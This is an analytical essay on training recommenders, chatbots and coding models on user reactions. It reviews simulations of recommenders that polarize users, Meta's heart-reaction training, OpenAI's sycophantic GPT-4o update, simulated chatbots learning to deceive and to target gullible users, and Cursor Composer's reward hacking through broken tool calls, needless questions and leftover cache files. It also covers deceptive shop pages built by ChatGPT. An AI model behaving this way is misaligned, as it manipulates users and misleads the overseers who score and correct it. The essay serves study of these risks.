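reward = value by current taste + value by starting taste + value by taste after random offers

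An item that only a changed user would enjoy scores well on the first term and badly on the others. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, according to each standard:

| Standard | Trained on immediate engagement | Trained on long-term engagement | Long-term training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
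| Taste after random offers | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by 31% and moved users into a narrow region of taste. Judged by their starting tastes, their eventual choices were worth about nothing. Training on immediate engagement moved them in the same direction, though much less. A myopic recommender can therefore change its users considerably even if its training doesn't reward it for doing so.

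The penalty kept users much closer to both reference points. Engagement was 30% lower, at 5.28 instead of 7.49, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but that a company that launches changes for gains of 0.3% would hardly accept. Compared with training on immediate engagement, the loss was about 8%. The penalized system scored best on the sum of the three standards, as expected, because that sum was its reward. Whether it treated users better depends on whether starting tastes and random offers are good reference points, since someone who came to love opera through good recommendations would count as a failure by both.

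A company can't observe real users' tastes directly. The researchers therefore trained a model on the items users had been offered and had chosen under earlier recommenders, and used it to predict how tastes would change under new ones. They had to assume that they knew how people choose given their tastes. The model ranked the systems correctly, but it overestimated the score of the one that most needed detecting. It estimated a total of 7.17 on the three standards for an unpenalized system trained on the simulated users' predicted behavior, when the true total was 3.36. For the penalized system, its estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52. A company that set a minimum acceptable score, rather than comparing systems, could therefore approve a recommender that shifted its users' tastes badly.

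### Simulating a recommender that polarizes

By Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' tastes. This definition separates a system that changes people as a side effect from one whose strategy depends on changing them.

In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

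Recommending only left-wing articles to this user would earn an average of 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her click rate to the maximum of 75%, showing those first would earn an average of 8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 clicks. A next-click learner would never show those eight articles, because each has a 10% chance of a click, compared with 40% for a left-wing article.

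Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each action. For left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked, then show mostly right-wing articles until about halfway through, and left-wing ones after that. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and used similar strategies on partisan users it had not been trained on. It showed centrists what they already preferred, because the rule did not apply to them. This contrast is good evidence that the strategy depended on being able to change users.

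A much cruder strategy earned about as many clicks. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry that the system learned to polarize users even though a less manipulative strategy would have done nearly as well. But the random recommendations included some articles from the opposing side, so the cruder strategy also polarized users a little by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much the system gained by polarizing users systematically.

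They did not test a penalty of their own. They argue that several remedies for reward tampering, in which a system alters how its reward is calculated, won't work here. Those remedies require that the information the system receives not depend on a user's hidden tastes. A recommender learns from clicks, which do depend on those tastes, so removing that dependence would leave it nothing to learn from.

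### From simulated users to real ones

Both simulations gave the learner an unusually easy problem. Users' tastes responded reliably within 10 or 30 steps, few things competed for their attention, and the recommender chose among only three sources in one simulation and six kinds of selection in the other. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, unlike the versions that large platforms use. Their result shows that polarizing users is a good strategy under their rule, but it doesn't show that a commercial system would find that strategy among millions of videos. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ.

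The rules also contradict each other. In the toy news site, people become more interested in whatever they see, but in the polarization simulation, partisans shown the other side's articles become more interested in their own side's. Kasirzadeh and Evans base their rule on a 2018 study of people exposed to opposing views on social media, but call the rule greatly simplified. If real users reacted as they do in the toy news site, showing right-wing articles to left-wing users would make them less partisan, and the learned strategy would fail.

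To show that a live system gains by changing its users, researchers would need evidence for each step that the simulations build into their rules. They could start by comparing long-exposed users with newcomers on the same feed, which would show whether exposure changes behavior and whether the changed users click more. Even if both were true, the system might only be predicting the next reaction. X's ranking wrongly treats outrage as interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), but a myopic learner, which optimizes only for the immediate reaction, could do the same.

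The missing evidence is the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition. A platform can't stop its recommendations from influencing people, but it could train two recommenders on the same logs and reward only the first for behavior that results from changed tastes. For the second, it would value later clicks by the tastes users had at the start. Researchers would give both systems the same user histories and compare their choices. If the first system more often picked items that brought little reward until users had changed, that would be strong evidence that it had learned to benefit from changing them. If the choices were the same, any shift in users would more likely be a side effect. Both conclusions would depend on how well the platform could model users' original tastes.

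A company that selects changes by A/B test could search its records for those that lowered the metric in the first week but beat the old version by the eighth. A one-week test would have rejected each of these launches. The company could then ask people who had used the new version whether they wanted to keep it, and offer some of them the old one back.

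## Language models trained on users' reactions

Chatbots get more direct feedback than recommender systems, which choose among videos that other people made. A chatbot writes its own replies, and users respond to each one with a heart, a thumbs-down or another message. Some companies now train their models on those responses, much as Cursor trains its coding model on programmers' reactions.

Training on users' reactions could change a model in three ways. Its tone could become warmer or more agreeable. It could learn to deceive users, if false statements earn better reactions than true ones. It could also learn targeting, which means giving harmful replies only to the people likely to reward them. The evidence for these three changes is very uneven, and much of it comes from simulated users.

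### From a tap to a changed model

Meta has published an unusually full account of the process. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on the heart emoji, or Love reaction, that people can attach to replies from the company's Meta AI chatbot. It works in three stages:

1. Servers log each reply, the conversation before it, and whether the user gave it a heart. Only about 0.1% of replies get one.
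2. A reward model learns to predict, from a conversation and a reply, how likely a heart is.
3. The language model writes four replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write replies like the one with the highest score.

For the second stage, the team collected a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because otherwise the reward model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. If *p* is the predicted chance of a heart, the penalty for each example is −log *p* when the user gave a heart and −log(1 − *p*) when they didn't. For a reply that got no heart, the penalty is 2.3 if the model predicted 90% but only 0.1 if it predicted 10%, so training pushes the predictions toward what users did.

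The third stage resembles the shop's test of button wordings, but compares replies by predicted hearts instead of sales. No user sees the competing replies during training, so the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly, even where those scores are wrong. Han and colleagues found that their reward model scored some proper refusals too low, because people rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. It was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

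The team chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day usage, but more hearts may not cause more return visits, since people who like a product may both leave hearts and come back.

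Even if hearts did make users more likely to return, the effect would be tiny. The team's largest increase in the rate of hearts was from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. If a 10-point increase raises the odds of returning by 8%, this one would raise them by about 0.02%. By the standard rule for sample sizes, a test would need over a billion users per variant to detect that effect. The correlation is a reason to prefer hearts to thumbs, but it gives little reason to expect that training on hearts improves retention.

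The reward model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts measured in live A/B tests. But none of those versions had been trained on the heart score, and a prediction can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

### More hearts and more farewells

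The team then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, both learned from paid annotators' judgments. They differed in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. A live A/B test covered at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
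|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 9.7% increase is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can leave many hearts.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye again and again to a user who kept typing gibberish. The language model learned to do this because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data.

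Han and colleagues call the extra use of "bye" reward hacking, but it explains little of the increase in hearts. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of replies would raise the rate of hearts by only about 2%, and the actual increase was 28%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. People may have liked that tone, or just felt that a heart was a natural response to it. The fall in the helpfulness score suggests they were not getting better answers.

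The farewells also show how closely training follows the chosen signal. A company that wants engagement would not want its chatbot to end conversations, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A company can reward longer conversations instead. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To increase engagement, the team built its main reward model from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. It also used predictions of users' behavior, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes, to help select training examples.

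Seven of the eight versions that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how deeply they used them. Over the project, the characters also went from following instructions 59.2% of the time to 84.8%, so people may have chatted more because the characters played their parts better. The tests can't distinguish this from a growing habit of chatting. They also form an outer loop that can favor changing users, though seven days leave little time for such changes to raise engagement.

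### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure with a similar signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, more recent data, and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

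Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and launched the new version.

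The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

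OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It published no comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

Researchers also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that a common test, which counts how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, doesn't separate the weight the model gives the user's opinion from its confidence in its original answer. Suppose one model assigns 95% probability to its answer and another assigns 55%. If both give the user's opinion the same small weight, the user's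 disagreement will change the second model's answer but not the first's. Later training mostly changes models' confidence in their answers, so a difference in how often they change them doesn't necessarily mean a difference in the weight they give the user's opinion.

Such a test also covers only part of what went wrong in April. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at several stages of training, includes a test closer to what happened. It gives models posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, and measures how often a model says the poster was not at fault when other readers said they were.

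After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. It also said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". As with the shopping app's endless feed, however, a long-term measure could favor flattery if people come to depend on it.

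### Ad text trained on clicks

Meta has also trained a model on clicks, which advertisers care about. Unlike hearts and thumbs, clicks show only interest, not an opinion of the text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. When an advertiser types a line about a bookshop, for example, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run.

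To build the reward model, the team used old ads that businesses had run with several texts but the same image, title and audience. In each pair, the text with the higher click rate counted as the better one. This is a cleaner comparison than most logs offer, because only the wording differs. AdLlama then learned to write text that maximized

predicted appeal − *β* × drift − *α* × length.

Drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from its writing before this training. *β* and *α* set the size of the two penalties. The team added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

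Over ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave about 35,000 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The confidence interval for the increase is about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked its suggestions. The extra variations complicate the main result a little, because Meta's software favors whichever variations perform best, so having more to choose from could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

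This is direct evidence that training on a business metric can change real people's behavior, but weaker evidence of how it does so. The team used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, and it judged the model by clicks rather than by the ads' accuracy or the buyers' satisfaction. The design also limits what AdLlama could learn, because advertisers can reject false claims about their own products, and the model rewrites an ad without knowing who will read it, so it can't tailor a message to a susceptible person.

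### Simulated users who reward bad advice

A chatbot often does know who is reading, from the conversation or from stored memories. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might do with that knowledge. They used language models to play the users, since training a real chatbot this way could hurt people. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training favored replies from the best-rated conversations over those from the worst. The researchers ran this in four settings:

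- **Therapy.** A user struggling with something like drinking or theft wants to give in, and rates the chatbot highly if it approves. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but the booking system fails, which the user can't see. It learned to claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling. Those who try it have a good experience and give better ratings afterward. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and more users went ahead.
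- **Politics.** A user's question reveals their views. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the views were.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Before it was trained on users' reactions, it behaved almost entirely well, except for some of its advice. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of this training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

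The advice setting is the most similar to the recommenders that gain by changing their users, because the better ratings come only after the user has acted on the advice. But the researchers made it a rule that risky choices turn out well, a setup they call unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which would give a chatbot more time to influence someone. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two turns.

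In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible and gave those users profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

To see why such a small group matters, suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time, while susceptible users approve of good advice 30% of the time and harmful advice 90%.

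| Strategy | Average approval when 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice for susceptible users only | 80.2% |

Training on average approval prevents a chatbot from giving harmful advice to everyone, because that would sharply lower its ratings. But the same training slightly favors targeting harmful advice at a few users. In an A/B test, a chatbot that did this would look like a modest improvement, and 98 out of 100 conversations would contain nothing wrong.

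The researchers checked the targeting by giving the trained chatbot two users who differed only in their character traits. It encouraged one and advised the other properly. The effect persisted even when the profile didn't explicitly describe the user as gullible. This shows that the chatbot used information about the user, but it could have learned which profiles go with which replies without predicting anyone's reaction. When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning first, it mostly justified harmful replies as good for the user, and sometimes endorsed deceiving people for their own benefit. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this doesn't establish how the chatbot chose its replies.

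### Safety data and judges

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep training on user ratings while preventing the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The tests were also poor at detecting the harm, since a chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original.

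The second method used another language model as a judge to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the chatbot was trained on them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with written principles and one with a five-point scale. Judges often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, a judge stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder for the judge to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned bad behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

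Stricter judges would also have drawbacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared answers that a model had revised with and without seeing a user's feedback. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the original problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges frequently preferred the version that still had it. A company that let such a judge overrule its users would lose some of their most useful feedback.

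The main weakness of the simulation is that nobody knows how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, or how consistently they would do so. Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn through training to find such people, but do not show that a particular product has such users. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on newer models, so it is also unclear whether stronger safety training would now prevent the behavior or whether a more capable model would discover it sooner.

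### Competing for simulated customers

The closest later work, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), used newer but small models and a commercial goal. The models competed to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. In each contest, a model wrote two messages from the same facts, such as an Amazon product description, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

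For the second version, the table compares each trained model with its untrained original on new products, candidates and news stories. Another language model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Contest | Model | Contests won by the trained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
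| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. One social media post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in the election messages and encouraged unsafe behavior more often in the social media posts.

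El and Zou describe this as trading honesty for success, but their headline figures make the trade-off look larger than it was. A "6.3% increase in sales" means winning 56.3% of the contests, not selling 6.3% more. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that they set beside it comes from the other training method, and it is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% of 1,024 pitches (about 23 to 27), which could easily be chance. The near-tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is too large to be explained by chance, but Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training.

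The results also depended on the audience. When the researchers replaced the simulated people's biographies with basic facts such as age and income, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average, but election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

In one test, real people compared Llama's sales pitches from before and after training on sales to simulated customers, and chose the later one in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The training therefore made the model more persuasive to humans, and perhaps slightly less honest as a side effect. Most of the gain did not come from deception. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading, so even if all of them had won, instead of half, they would account for 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points above an even split.

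### What has appeared with real users

Of the three possible changes, only the change in tone is well documented in a live product. The withdrawn version of GPT-4o also gave different advice, urging users to act on impulses, but OpenAI did not describe it as deliberately stating falsehoods or singling out particular users to harm.

The best evidence of deception involves human evaluators rather than customers. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which models trained on people's approval learned to mislead them about whether factual answers and code were correct. These evaluators are more like code reviewers than customers, who often have less chance to check an answer, as in the booking setting, and may rate a false one before discovering the problem.

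No published study has shown a chatbot in a real product learning to target susceptible people. Meta's chatbot versions trained on heart reactions gained the most hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be more vulnerable. But hearts were already common in those conversations, and a uniformly warmer tone would produce the same pattern.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because few of the measurements could have found targeting. Companies mostly publish averages, and in the example with 2% susceptible users, average approval rises. A company could test for targeting by sending a chatbot the same request with different stored memories, some of which suggest that the user is lonely or easily led, and comparing the advice. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. A good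 adviser also treats a lonely person differently, so someone would still have to judge whether any difference in the advice helped the user or was only meant to get a better rating.

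## Coding models trained on developers' reactions or asked to raise sales

Programmers react to the code an AI writes for them, and users later react to the finished software. Cursor has trained its models on programmers' reactions. Researchers have asked models to build shop pages that get users to buy more, but have not trained them on any sales.

### Simulating the computer but not the person

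Coding models learn mostly in simulated environments, each with a copy of a codebase on an isolated computer, a task, and a way to score the result. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes creating tasks by having an agent remove a feature from a working program. The model then has to write the feature again, and the program's tests determine the reward.

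Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of the real setting to imitate. Programmers leave a lot unsaid. In CursorBench, a set of test tasks that Cursor took from its own engineers' work, the median request is 390 characters long, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code. A test suite can check those lines, but it doesn't measure how annoyed a user would be if the model misunderstood the request.

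Models can also sometimes tell a simulation from a real job, according to Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says the model then tries tricks that might earn more reward. He gives no figures, but any such tricks make a model's behavior in a simulation a worse guide to how it will behave with customers. Training on live use avoids both problems, because the code and the programmer are real.

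### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor first used live training for Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has many reactions to learn from.

Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified reward that teaches this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

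0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The training update has the same form as the one for YouTube's recommender, but counts only the reward for the current suggestion. It works properly only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version and collect reactions to it before the next update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

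The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab improved mainly by interrupting people less. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 30, but they would reject only 49 instead of 70.

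Tab is a myopic learner, so it gets no reward for teaching programmers to accept suggestions without reading them. But if they fell into that habit anyway, their acceptances would still count as successes. Programmers also accept or reject suggestions very quickly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of this training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't accepted it within ten seconds. In that time, a programmer can see whether a line looks right but often can't find out whether it is correct.

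### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in several places, and the programmer may reply with a correction or a complaint. Cursor trains it on live use in a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users.
2. Its software records their interactions, which add up to billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes).
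3. Cursor converts their responses into rewards.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal settings, according to those rewards.
5. The new version takes a series of tests, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters for the same reason as with Tab, and Jackson and colleagues add that training on data from an older version would make the model more likely to overdo a behavior that has stopped helping.

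In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count.

One would expect all three changes from a better programming assistant, but the first two also depend on what the programmer notices. Programmers may keep an edit because it is good or because they haven't looked at it closely. They may also complain less because the code improved or because the model describes its work more convincingly.

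### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking during this training. The first involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

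Broken calls let Composer avoid likely penalties on hard tasks. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, real attempts average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call brought no penalty because Cursor threw the example away. Training can't directly reinforce a discarded example, so Composer probably learned to make broken calls indirectly. Each penalty made real attempts at hard tasks less likely, and broken calls became more likely in their place. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

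This hack exploited the scoring code. It would have worked no matter how programmers reacted to a broken call, because the training didn't include those reactions. The hack may show that Composer could predict its own failures, but it isn't evidence that Composer could predict or influence people.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Tab also gets zero reward for showing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing when a suggestion was unlikely to help. A programmer who asks Composer for a change usually wants it made. Because of a quirk in the reward, the pressure to ask questions never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

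Composer's questions changed what programmers did, since they had to write an answer instead of judging an edit. But Composer benefited whatever they answered, and whether or not their opinions changed, because it avoided a bad reaction by giving them no edit to judge. I would class this as another exploit of the scoring rule, though one that worked through the conversation.

Composer would be steering the programmer if it made a doubtful edit and added a confident summary that persuaded the programmer to keep the code. Both of Cursor's measures of user reactions would improve, and the reward would depend on a belief that the model had influenced. Cursor has not reported such a case, but models trained on human evaluators' approval have learned to mislead those evaluators about whether code was correct.

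### Do users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. They write that each attempted hack with real users "essentially becomes a bug report", whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

Their other argument is that raising a reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but whether the reward captures what users want is what a company most needs to find out. Both hacks arose because it didn't. People who asked for edits and got broken tool calls or needless questions were presumably unhappy, but their unhappiness didn't lower the reward for that behavior.

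The idea that hacks become bug reports has some support, since a drop in code editing on real jobs exposed the needless questions. But Cursor caught the problem only because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code. Its staff then had to rewrite the reward, because the training would not have corrected itself.

Users also have to notice a fault soon enough for their reaction to affect training. Composer typically gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit that crashes the program will draw a complaint in that time. One that charges customers twice when a coupon expires may not cause trouble for weeks, and by then Cursor may have released dozens of newer versions of Composer.

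Training on early reactions could turn visible faults into hidden ones. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 edits cause an error as soon as the programmer runs the code, and the model learns to wrap half of these edits in code that catches the error and continues without reporting it. The programmer would see 50 errors instead of 100, keep more edits and complain less. Both measures of user reactions would improve, but there would still be 100 faults, and the 50 hidden ones would turn up later as missing orders.

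A company could wait a month before scoring each edit, but it would lose the five-hour cycle and would have to work out which of many edits caused a problem. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent anyway, but clearer, as agents work for hours on their own and users judge a finished result. Such feedback should help with faults that appear only when the parts run together, but a user who returns after several hours has seen less of how the agent worked.

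Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer specialized for particular organizations. Such a version could learn a team's coding conventions, but also which kinds of mistakes the team tends to miss.

### What later versions changed

Cursor trained Composer 2 with more explicit rules for using tools and editing code. It added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. In some training environments, it checked tool calls more strictly than the live product does. It also wrote evaluations of how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when it should only answer a question. These cover both sides of the choice between editing and not editing, which the clarifying questions had distorted.

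During this training, the model also began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal and ignore its other tools. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them when needed.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor changed how the model learns from a single mistake. In a job with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model to produce probabilities closer to those when the hint is absent. This correction doesn't depend on what the programmer thinks of the finished job.

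Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, and the model found new shortcuts in them. When it had to rebuild a deleted function, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the answer. In another task, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a third party's code. Cursor discovered these hacks with monitoring tools that use AI agents. In both kinds of training, monitoring found hacks that the reward had missed.

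The main text of the Composer 2 report and the Composer 2.5 announcement describe simulated training, and neither mentions learning from live reactions. They don't show whether Cursor continued the five-hour cycle with these models. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, now calls the product Grok Build.

### Deceptive shop pages from neutral requests

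Programmers' reactions are an even weaker check on code that harms someone else. A programmer may test a shop page thoroughly, like it, and not mind that it misleads customers.

In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people with some knowledge of web programming to build pages for an invented sneaker shop, using the free version of ChatGPT. Ten made a product catalog and ten made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page, either to make customers prefer the shop's own shoe or to get more sign-ups.

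The researchers wanted ChatGPT to choose the methods, so they kept only sessions with neutral prompts. A participant could ask for more sales, but not for a bigger button or a way to "force" people to sign up. The researchers then looked for deceptive designs, meaning features that push or trick users into choices they might not otherwise make.

Six of the 20 first versions contained at least one such design, mostly mild ones such as placing the shop's own shoe first. After the two further requests, all 20 did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The designs included 18 discounts, 11 customer reviews or testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and 7 low-stock warnings. ChatGPT knew nothing about the shop's stock, and the shop had no customers to write reviews. ChatGPT never warned about the effect of these designs on shoppers, and in one reply it recommended messages such as "Only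 a few left!" to create a fear of missing out.

Only four participants raised concerns. Most were satisfied with the pages, so a model trained on their reactions would probably have been rewarded well for making them.

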